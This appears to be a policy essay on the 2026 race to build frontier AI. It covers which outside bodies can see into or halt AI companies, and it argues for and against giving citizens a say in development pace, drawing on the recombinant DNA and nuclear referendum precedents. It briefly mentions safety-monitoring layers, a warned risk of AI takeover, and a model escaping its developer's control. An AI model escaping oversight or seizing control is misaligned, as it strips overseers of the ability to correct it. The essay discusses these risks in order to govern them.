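Some critics think the language of racing is itself the problem. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive measures as aggression and responds in kind, leaving both less safe. The essay argues that by emphasizing hostility toward China, he makes the conflict he fears more likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that competition between the United States and China has delayed an international framework for safe AI.

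In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI. A country could be ahead in some capabilities and behind in others, by a little or a lot, for a month or a decade. It isn't obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why having one would matter more than factories, energy, minerals and allies. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those things, the United States may not be able to control it either.

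The stag hunt shows how talk could create a race between players who don't want one. Each speech about beating China lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will pace. Once that estimate falls below two-thirds, in the example above, racing becomes Beijing's sensible choice, and Washington can then point to Beijing's speed as proof that it was right. A race that started this way would still be real, because once both sides have built data centers and trained models out of fear of each other, neither can end it just by changing what it says.

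Others accept that the race is real and want to win it. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI rather than authoritarian states, because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone. It also argued that democracies already have far more computing power. Trump and Sacks also want the United States to win, but they reject the idea that safety requires a slowdown. Amodei shares their goal but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because he thinks a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful. Bauschard, despite his criticisms, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

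The case for winning the race is strongest if the lead would be large, the lead would last, and the winner could control the AI it built. Bauschard's questions fairly challenge the first two assumptions, and the behavior of AI agents in 2026 casts some doubt on the third. Even if all three are correct, they only support staying ahead of China, and a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and still do that.

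### Who can see and who can stop

"Unsupervised" can mean that nobody outside the companies sees what they are doing, or that nobody outside can make them stop. By the end of 2026, several outside bodies could see at least part of the work, but very few could stop any of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents it demands and models it evaluates | Sale of a model in the EU, but not training elsewhere |
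| California | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Nothing directly, though it can seek fines |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal practices, within limits the company sets | Nothing |
| The companies | Nearly everything they do themselves | Their own training, internal use and releases |

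The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that stood to lose European customers might delay a release everywhere. But the Commission can't halt a training run in California, and it has little power over a model used only inside a company's American offices. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027.

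California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California can penalize a company for breaking these rules, but it can't order the company to develop AI more slowly. The plans and reports may also be less informative than they appear. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework solely to satisfy SB 53, separate from the policy it treats as its own, and he doubts that officials could prevent a determined company from gaming such reports.

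The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord does not set a single testing method or create a government-appointed auditor. An auditor who finds a problem reports it to the board committee, so the company decides what to do about it.

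Embedded evaluators can see more because they work among the staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access similar to employees'. Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says neither has given the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Few organizations have the skill and reputation for the job, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

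Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside them. The comparison makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a public authority that can punish the bank, while an AI evaluator can only report a problem and, in the worst case, resign. Landemore and Tang add that evaluators who are hired by a company and judge it by thresholds it set itself can't reassure its rivals, let alone a foreign government.

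International supervision is weaker still. Dossier argues that nobody could verify an agreement with China, because AI progress gives off no gas that a satellite could detect and inspectors couldn't cover such a large authoritarian country. This overlooks other possible evidence, such as data centers, chips and power use. But Dossier is right that no inspectorate exists and that an agreement without one would depend on each side trusting the other.

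Companies have done most of the stopping so far. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic won't use the new model to make future ones more capable. Anthropic can still use its older models, so the wait will slow research only by as much as the new model would have helped more than the older ones.

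Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm most of this. Outsiders never saw the original start date for pretraining, and the company decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept launching products during the autumn. It accepts that the company did postpone something, since the prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

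Other promises are vaguer. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will slow down without waiting for Congress, and that Altman insists pacing does not mean stopping. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal but added that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That might prevent some misuse, but capabilities inside the companies would keep rising at the same rate.

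In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know what a model can do in practice. Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the *ModelTalk* panel, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier.

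Companies that want to agree on such limits also face antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from jointly holding back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed an antitrust waiver for AI companies in September, and critics fear that a waiver would make the companies less accountable. American law can therefore make it harder for companies to agree to slow down, while leaving each of them free to race.

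Amodei has proposed a federal law that would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The law would lengthen the 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it further. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety. Companies in the United States are under no such legal limits today.

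Passing such a law takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code have come to do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. Congress could still give an agency the power to stop a training run, and a president who wanted a slowdown could press for one. The American government has the means to control AI companies but has declined to do so under Trump, so the claim that "no outside body can slow them down" is too strong if it means that control is impossible.

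Evaluators, auditors and some officials now see parts of what the companies do, but the race is still unsupervised if supervision includes the power to intervene. Although the European Commission can keep a finished model off the EU market, no outside body has a legal mandate to slow the rise in capabilities at the leading American companies.

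## The case for giving citizens a say in the speed of AI development

A government could slow the leading AI companies through a regulator, without involving the public. The case for citizen input therefore has to show why ordinary people should take part, not only why someone should supervise the companies. Its advocates make four main arguments, about consent, conflicts of interest, value judgments and trust between rivals.

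### A say in speed and a say in behavior

*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratizing AI": wider access to AI, wider participation in building it, a wider share of the profits, and shared decisions about how to govern it. Only shared governance gives the public direct influence over speed, but many proposals for it address other issues. For instance, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* calls for a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, which would affect the adoption of AI rather than the speed of its development.

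Other proposals concern how chatbots behave. AI companies write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out the values their models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests that a representative council of 100 Americans, chosen at random and briefed for three months, pick three constitutions from those that companies, researchers and petitioners submit. AI companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council could favor more honest or more cautious chatbots, but its choices would not limit how fast companies train new models.

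The two kinds of say can overlap. If METR is right that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, a constitution that forbade models from helping design their successors would slow progress considerably.

Wide access may also depend on the pace of AI development. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, prefers pausing frontier AI but sketches a fallback in which everybody gets a personal AI assistant. Each new generation would improve too little to defeat all the older assistants combined, so a developer that kept the newest one for itself couldn't dominate everyone else. He gives this gradual approach perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of preventing such hoarding. It would also need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow.

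### Consent

The consent argument starts from the danger:

1. Rapid development of more capable AI exposes everybody to a risk of grave harm.
2. People whom somebody else exposes to a grave risk should have a say in whether that person takes it.
3. The public has almost no say in how fast AI companies go.
4. So the public should get one.

Altman once made a similar point when he talked about letting people elect representatives to a governance board, though OpenAI never held such an election. In a remark quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, he said that if he were one of those people, he would ask why OpenAI's founders got to decide what happened to him.

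Premise 2 asks only that citizens have a say. A patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else, but nobody can opt out alone from a risk to the whole planet. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one person stop any technology. A vote doesn't produce everyone's consent either, since the losing side hasn't agreed. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* raises this problem in a critique of an OpenAI report that uses the word "we" 18 times. It argues that democratic governments act for temporary coalitions and force everyone else to obey.

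The most common objection is that people have already consented by using AI, since they could stop if they disliked what the companies were doing. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and about half of American adults now use a chatbot.

But consent has to be informed and free. Few users know what the companies are building next, and some use AI because their employer requires it or because they fear falling behind colleagues who use it. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes people inside these systems as having "no exit and no voice". The phrase is too strong for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but not for someone whose bank uses AI to judge loan applications.

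Even people who make a free and informed choice to use chatbots haven't consented to the risks of developing new models. A woman who takes the bus to work hasn't agreed to let the bus company test an experimental vehicle on her street. The half of American adults who don't use chatbots face the same risk from an accident with a frontier model. Chatbot use does show that many people value these products, so it is better evidence of what people would lose if development slowed than of their consent.

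*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Himmelreich thinks the call for broad participation rests on weak grounds because AI doesn't create the kind of power that needs public approval. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out his reasoning before disputing it. He argues that participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It might be justified where somebody exercises coercive power, where the effects are pervasive, or where people are bound together in a cooperative system. Himmelreich believes AI meets none of these conditions. In his view, a court's software is coercive only because courts already are, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the software.

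Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so much that people can't opt out of it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. They also say that no one can separate the effects of a technology from those of the society that builds and uses it.

Their reply supports giving people a say in adoption more than in speed. Premise 1 is a better answer on speed, because a dangerous model could injure people even if no court or bank had adopted it. Himmelreich's paper came out ten months before ChatGPT, and none of the three conditions is about exposure to a catastrophe.

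Someone who considers the danger a hoax, as Trump does, will reject premise 1, but *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, suggests a version of the argument that doesn't need it. Leading companies have made it their mission to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. The essay asks whether pursuing that goal is itself consistent with democratic values, a fair question even if the technology turns out to be safe.

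The consent argument still doesn't fully justify citizen input. People who live near a chemical plant have a strong claim to protection from explosions, but in most countries a safety agency sets the limits without a vote by the neighbors. Exposure to risk entitles people to a decision-maker who answers to them. Whether they should also take part in the decision depends on how well that decision-maker does the job.

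### Conflict of interest

The conflict-of-interest argument is about the people who decide now:

1. Those who set the pace of AI keep a large share of the gains from going faster and would bear only a small share of the harm from a disaster.
2. People in that position tend to go faster than is best for everyone, even if they are sincere.
3. A decision is more likely to serve everyone if people without that stake share in it.
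4. So members of the public should share in decisions about the pace.

The stakes of AI development are large. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, making hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each. In its filing, the company had warned that it might deploy models whose behavior it couldn't adequately verify.

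A sincere company can still make a choice that is bad for everyone else, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a stronger model would bring $100 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep $20 billion, but would add a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, twice the benefits, so building the model is a bad choice for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, its expected loss is only $15 billion, so going ahead leaves it $5 billion better off on average.

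If there is no risk of an accident, the same gap between private and public gains can make a company too slow. If the model is safe but costs $30 billion to train, a company that keeps only $20 billion of the benefit won't train it. The conflict of interest is a reason to distrust the pace the companies choose, but whether that pace is too fast depends on the size of the danger.

Executives' proposals for regulation deserve the same suspicion. The New Republic notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in rules that preserve their business model. A leading company might welcome a slowdown that made it harder for others to catch up.

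Critics can accept all this and still see no need for citizen input. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is an independent authority, and Americans already elect a legislature that can create one. Himmelreich objects that broader participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that create new injustices. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

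Advocates reply that existing institutions aren't responding adequately to the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. The federal government has provided neither. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) adds that Americans have lost confidence in both the federal government and technology executives.

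Neither point proves that Congress fails to represent people. Legislators are supposed to weigh poll results against other considerations, and people can distrust a government that represents them fairly. In 2024, voters also elected a president whose party had promised to repeal the previous administration's order on AI safety, so a supporter of rapid development can argue that the public has had a say.

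Elections are a crude way to express a view on the pace of AI development, though. Voters choose a candidate for many reasons, and AI is seldom among the main ones. Elections are also infrequent. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years between congressional elections. An assembly or a ballot on AI alone would give legislators clearer instructions than elections do, without replacing them. Himmelreich might not object to that in principle, since he ends by asking how society should democratize AI, not whether it should.

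Citizens have their own interests in how fast AI develops. Some hold technology shares in their pension funds, some fear for their jobs, and others are waiting for a cure for a disease. But a representative group of citizens holds those interests in roughly the same proportions as the population, whereas almost everyone on a company's board gains if the company does well.

This advantage disappears if the company runs the process. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: The Right to AI* that inviting people to take part without giving them real power is "participation-washing". They build on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. In their version for AI, user surveys rank low, and a company that takes some public feedback into account ranks only one step higher. Maas and Moreno Inglés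 think real control would require the power to refuse to have an AI system developed at all, which designers seldom offer. For the pace of AI, this would mean the power to refuse a training run.

### Value judgment

Supporters of the value-judgment argument don't need to assume that anybody has bad motives:

1. Choosing a pace for AI means deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit.
2. Technical knowledge can inform that choice, but it can't settle it, because the answer also depends on values about which reasonable people differ.
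3. When a decision that affects everyone turns on such values, expertise gives nobody a special right to make it.
4. So citizens should help decide.

Austin quotes Altman's recent explanation of why OpenAI disagrees with Anthropic about strict guardrails, in which he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin claims that the vast majority of people would reject this trade. That goes beyond the evidence, since people accept many bad things for the benefits of cars and medicines. The better objection is that Altman's skill at running an AI company doesn't qualify him to decide how many bad things are acceptable.

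Invented numbers can make it easier to separate facts from values. Suppose AI would save 6 million lives in the coming year, and that waiting a year would lose those lives but lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would then save 8 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion) and lose 6 million. The lives saved and lost would be equal if the reduction were 0.075 points.

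Experts can try to estimate the 0.1 points and the 6 million, but their training doesn't settle whether to treat a near-certain loss and an unlikely catastrophe as equal when the expected deaths are equal, or whether to count the people who would never be born. Counting them would justify delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Someone who will die without a new treatment, however, may want to go ahead even if the risk is much higher.

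Publix, a Berlin center for journalism, argues that good collective decisions about AI need people who can resist attempts to present corporate decisions as purely technical. Mushkani and colleagues want the public to help set AI's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks.

The natural objection is that the public knows too little. Most Americans in the quiz described earlier couldn't say how a chatbot produces an answer, and Himmelreich warns that wider participation is morally shortsighted and creates oversights of its own. Advocates usually answer that citizens should choose the goals and the acceptable level of risk, while specialists estimate the dangers and write the rules. Voters can similarly say how safe a nuclear power station should be without understanding reactor physics.

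A person's view of the right pace for AI development depends heavily on how dangerous they think it is, and specialists disagree widely about how great the danger is. Citizens would have to decide which specialists to believe, and whoever chose which specialists spoke to them could influence the result. But elected politicians face the same difficulty, as do jurors who hear opposing medical experts. These problems are a strong reason not to hold a snap vote among people who have had no briefing, but a weaker reason not to ask people who have had time to hear both sides.

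But critics say AI is advancing too fast to allow time for an assembly. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. An assembly that took six months would finish with evidence about outdated models. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold over those six months.

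*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens set limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly in an emergency and everyone knows what those officials may do. Citizens could decide, for example, that training must stop if a model escapes its developer's control, and leave officials to judge when that has happened. Another assembly could later review whether the officials had stayed within the limits. This works better for dangers that people can describe beforehand than for surprises.

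It also matters whether companies may keep training models while citizens deliberate, because slow deliberation favors speed if training continues and delay if it stops. Whoever sets that starting rule therefore makes part of the decision before the citizens do.

### Assurance

The assurance argument, from Landemore and Tang, doesn't depend on anyone's right to be heard:

1. Companies and governments that would prefer to slow down together keep racing because they can't be sure that the others will slow down.
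2. They would slow down if a witness whom they all believed could tell them that the others were doing so.
3. Companies, the evaluators they engage and rival governments can't be that witness, because each belongs to one side or depends on it.
4. A citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments could be.

An imperfect witness can still persuade a developer to slow down. In the earlier stag hunt example, a developer slowed down if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same, which is odds of 2 to 1. Suppose it starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier the witness's report is if true than if false, so a report that the rival has slowed down must be at least twice as likely when the rival has done so as when it is cheating. If the witness always recognizes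 an honest rival, it needs to catch only half of the cheats.

A more suspicious developer needs a more reliable witness. If the developer initially thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is complying, or odds of 1 to 3, it needs a report of compliance that is six times as likely when the rival is complying as when it is cheating, so the witness must catch five cheats in six. The witness's independence matters so much because a report changes nothing if the developer thinks the witness would say the same thing whatever the rival did.

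Choosing an assembly's members by lottery makes it hard to pack with supporters, and the members have no careers in AI to protect. But they can't inspect a data center themselves, so they would depend on technical experts to check whether a company was keeping its promises. A government that distrusts the experts has little reason to trust citizens who repeat their findings. The assembly could help by choosing the inspectors, questioning them in public and refusing to endorse a weak report. Its independence would also need protection, because an authoritarian government could threaten members who live in its territory.

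The most obvious objection is that one country's citizens can't bind another's. An American assembly has no authority over a Chinese company, and Beijing would have little reason to believe the assembly. The proposal therefore calls for a global body. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that such a body could overcome this problem and educate millions of people about AI governance. Organizers were already setting one up in March 2025, with an initial focus on climate change.

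A global assembly couldn't bind anyone, but it could still serve as a witness if companies and governments really want to slow down together. American companies seem more likely to want this than the US and Chinese governments, so the assurance argument is stronger for the companies.

Secrecy is a separate problem. Companies will want redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's report, and governments have good reasons to hide military uses and security weaknesses. An assembly with American and Chinese members could see only what each side was willing to show the other.

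A citizens' assembly can do much of its work without access to secrets. Citizens don't need a model's code to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and inspectors could report whether a company had crossed an agreed limit without revealing its methods. In American criminal cases involving classified material, a judge can similarly let jurors see a summary instead of the original document. But citizens who see only a summary have to trust the people who wrote it, and the reason for having an assembly was distrust of the existing witnesses.

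### Who counts as affected

If people should have a say because AI endangers them, it is hard to justify limiting that say to the citizens of one country. A column in the South African publication Daily Maverick argues that the public has a legitimate claim on the governance of any system that shapes billions of lives. People outside the United States can evidently lose from a slower pace as well as from a faster one. European technology shares fell by around 2% when markets opened on the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown, according to Eunews.

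Political philosophers have two main rules for deciding who should get a vote. One includes everybody whose interests the decision affects. For frontier AI that means nearly everyone alive, and no institution could give them all an equal vote. The other includes only people who would have to obey the decision. This rule fits ordinary laws well, but a limit on training runs applies mainly to AI companies, so on a strict reading they would have the best claim to vote on it and the people in danger would have none.

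Future people can't vote under either rule. The people a catastrophe would prevent from ever existing have the most at stake, while a delay of a few years would usually do later generations little harm, since they would still inherit the cures. Counting their interests tends to favor caution, unless a delay would let an authoritarian state gain lasting control. Children, a less speculative case, will live longest with the results and can't vote in national elections.

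Dickens adds animals and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might one day have experiences. He points out that even if AI protected every person's freedom, that wouldn't automatically help beings who can't assert their rights. Digital minds pose an especially odd problem because a decision about the pace of AI development could determine how many of them exist.

None of this justifies the present arrangement, in which a few executives and officials decide for everyone. A national vote excludes most of the people affected, but fewer than a company board does. Their exclusion matters more after a country has voted, however, because the majority may treat its victory as permission to ignore them.

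### Recombinant DNA

The best-known case of scientists slowing their own research comes from the 1970s, when biologists learned to insert genes from one species into another. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Their careers depended on the research, so the case shows that scientists sometimes restrain their work despite a conflict of interest. They also decided on everyone else's behalf, which would be objectionable under the consent argument.

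In 1976 the people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got involved when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city convened a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the city allowed the research to continue with safeguards much like those from Asilomar.

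The citizens added delay and largely agreed with the scientists, but they showed that people without special training could follow a technical dispute and reach a workable decision. Residents who had feared a plague also had an answer from neighbors who faced the same danger. Observer credits the clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to Cambridge. The rules may have helped, though the companies also had Harvard and MIT nearby.

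The Cambridge case supports the reply that ordinary people can handle the subject, but it is less reassuring about competition. During the review, the city asked its universities to hold off on the riskier experiments, but it had no authority over laboratories in California, where rivals of the Harvard biologists were trying to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech and its partners succeeded first, in 1978. The wait in Cambridge was at most one of several reasons, but an AI company would also worry about losing to rivals who didn't have to wait.

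### Nuclear power

Several European countries have let voters decide on nuclear power. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, which was already complete and has never operated. The vote shows that citizens can stop an expensive technology at a late stage and have companies and governments comply.

The referendum also illustrates the objections. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted on him rather than the reactor. The utilities built a coal-fired plant as a replacement, and voters hadn't been asked about its pollution. Austrians also still live near Czech reactors that they can't vote on.

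Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power had a different flaw, because all three options promised an eventual phase-out and voters who wanted to keep nuclear power had no option to vote for. Parliament then set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out, later dropped it, and still allows reactors to run. Whoever writes the options on an AI ballot could similarly leave out "faster" or "stop".

Switzerland offers a better model for a vote on pace. In 1990 its voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants but rejected a complete phase-out. In 2003, after the moratorium expired, they declined to renew it, and in 2017 they approved a law that banned new plants. The Swiss could change direction as the evidence and their views changed. Ten years would be very long for AI, but a short moratorium that lapses unless voters renew it would avoid a permanent decision based on one year's models.

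### A vote to go faster

Voters sometimes choose to speed up research, though most discussion of citizen input assumes that the public would choose a slower pace. In 2004, after President George W. Bush had restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, 59% of California's voters approved $3 billion in state borrowing to fund stem cell research because they wanted cures sooner. Many opponents believed that the research killed human beings, so in their view the vote excluded those with the most to lose.

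An AI vote could go the same way in a country where people are more hopeful about the technology than Americans are, or in the United States after a medical breakthrough. Anyone who relies on the value-judgment argument would have to accept the result, provided voters had heard the evidence. If they would not, they are only using the argument to ask for a slowdown. The conflict-of-interest argument also gives no reason to overturn the result, unless the companies paid for the campaign. A global assembly could even favor a faster pace and still serve its purpose under the assurance argument, which is to report honestly whether everyone kept to the agreed limit.

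The consent argument is harder to satisfy. If Californians pay for research, most of the cost falls on them. But if Americans vote for faster AI, they accept a danger on behalf of people in Lagos and Jakarta who had no vote. Those people can make the same complaint against American voters that Americans now make against the companies. A vote to go slower also affects outsiders, some of whom will wait longer for a treatment. Most people think it is worse to put strangers in danger than to make them wait for a benefit. If that is right, a country needs more agreement from the rest of the world to speed up than to slow down, though a patient in Lagos who needs the treatment soon may disagree.

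## Ways of asking citizens, and what happened when they were tried

Citizens can influence a decision about AI by answering a poll, voting in a referendum, commenting on a draft law or spending several weekends in a citizens' assembly. These methods differ in how much people learn before they answer and in whether anyone has to act on the result. Governments and AI companies have tried most of them on AI issues such as scam advertisements, chatbot behavior or jobs. However, only pollsters seem to have asked the public directly about the speed of frontier AI development.

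### Six ways of asking

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What they decide | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample, usually of 1,000 to 5,000 people | Nothing, or a sentence or two | Answers to the pollster's questions | Nobody |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Whatever campaigns and the press tell them | Yes or no to a fixed text | The government, if the law makes the result binding |
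| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Whatever they look up | Comments on a proposal | Nobody |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred | Briefing papers and experts' answers | Private answers to one questionnaire, before and after | Nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 500 people chosen by lot | Several days of evidence and discussion | Joint recommendations | Whoever promised to, if anyone did |
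| Company exercise | Users, or a sample the company recruits | Anything from nothing to a full briefing | Principles or preferences for a product | Nobody, unless the company binds itself |

Polls cover a population well and cost little, but respondents answer within seconds. Rose observes that most people want action on AI, but few agree on what should come first or who should be responsible. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, the introduction to an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) likewise treats polls as broad indicators that can't determine what sort of regulation people want.

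A consultation can reach more people than a poll. *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), a press release from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung published in Vietnam Investment Review, reports that over 18,000 people joined a Finnish consultation in 2024. It ran on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. But people choose whether to take part, so a consultation on the pace of AI would attract campaigners, investors and company lobbyists more than people with no strong view.

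Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both give a cross-section of the public time to learn about an issue. In a deliberative poll, people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again, so organizers can measure how opinions changed. Members of an assembly write their own recommendations, so they can reject every option they were given and propose another. This matters for the speed of AI progress because most of the possibilities are neither "stop" nor "carry on".

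### How much power changes hands

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposed six "Democracy Levels" for grading how much power an organization hands over, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The paper's own example is about rules on AI persuasion, while the table applies the same definitions to a company's training schedule.

| Level | What citizens do | What that would mean for the pace of AI |
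|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company sets its schedule alone |
| 1 | Inform the decision | An assembly recommends more caution, and the company decides what that means |
| 2 | Specify the decision | An assembly writes a usable limit, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Bind the company | The limit takes effect, and the company has no veto |
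| 4 | Bind it automatically | A binding assembly meets whenever a set condition arises, such as a plan to train a much more capable model |
| 5 | Govern the process itself | Citizens' bodies also decide when and how such assemblies meet |

Polls, consultations and deliberative polls stop at level 1. A binding referendum reaches level 3, or level 4 if the law requires one for every decision of a certain kind. An assembly could operate at any level above 0, but most have only given advice.

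A grade measures power but not how well citizens use it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, reaches level 4 for individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. So Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants mirror the population, learn enough and resist manipulation, whether the organization can bind itself, and whether outsiders trust the result. They warn that giving more power to a weak process can lock everyone into a bad decision.

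The hardest part of an agreement on pace would be getting directors to bind themselves. If they promise to obey an assembly but can withdraw that promise a month later, the assembly is still only advising them. A law or an enforceable contract could make the promise binding. The assembly's power could also be temporary, since the framework allows decisions that bind for two years or until a model passes a particular test.

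### How an assembly on pace would run

Nobody has held a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI progress, but the usual method is well established. Organizers start by wording the question. Asking what a developer should have to prove before it trains a more capable model, and who should check, would be more useful than asking "Is AI moving too fast?", which would produce another expression of unease.

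Organizers send invitations to a large random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept to select members who match the country on age, sex, education and region. Those quotas don't correct for interest in the subject. Suppose 60% of adults think AI is moving too fast and 6% of them accept, compared with 3% of everyone else. For every 100 invitations, 3.6 people who think AI is moving too fast will accept, along with 1.2 others, so 75% of the volunteers will hold that opinion. Organizers can also ask about AI on the acceptance form and match members to the population's opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change.

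An assembly's size also affects who is represented. In a purely random assembly of 100, a group that makes up 5% of the population has only a 0.6% chance of being absent (0.95¹⁰⁰). The same group has a 60% chance of being absent from a single table of ten (0.95¹⁰), so facilitators need to mix the tables between sessions.

Members next hear evidence about what current models can do, what might go wrong, and who would lose from a delay. Specialists disagree about nearly all of this, so advocates of faster development and advocates of slower development should each choose some of the witnesses. The organizers should repeat the briefing on capabilities just before the vote, because the models will probably have improved since the first session.

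Facilitators keep a few confident speakers from taking over. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes an online trial on social care in the London borough of Camden, where 41 residents chosen by lot met for three sessions. Demos tried audio-only rooms in the hope that people would feel more comfortable speaking. This made little difference, and several participants said they would have preferred to see one another.

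Finally, members draft proposals, amend them and vote, usually in secret. A narrow majority in a small assembly is weak evidence of what citizens nationwide would want if they were informed. If informed citizens were evenly divided on a proposal, an assembly of 100 would give it 60 or more votes about 3% of the time by chance. The real figure is higher, because members persuade one another and one good speaker can change a dozen votes.

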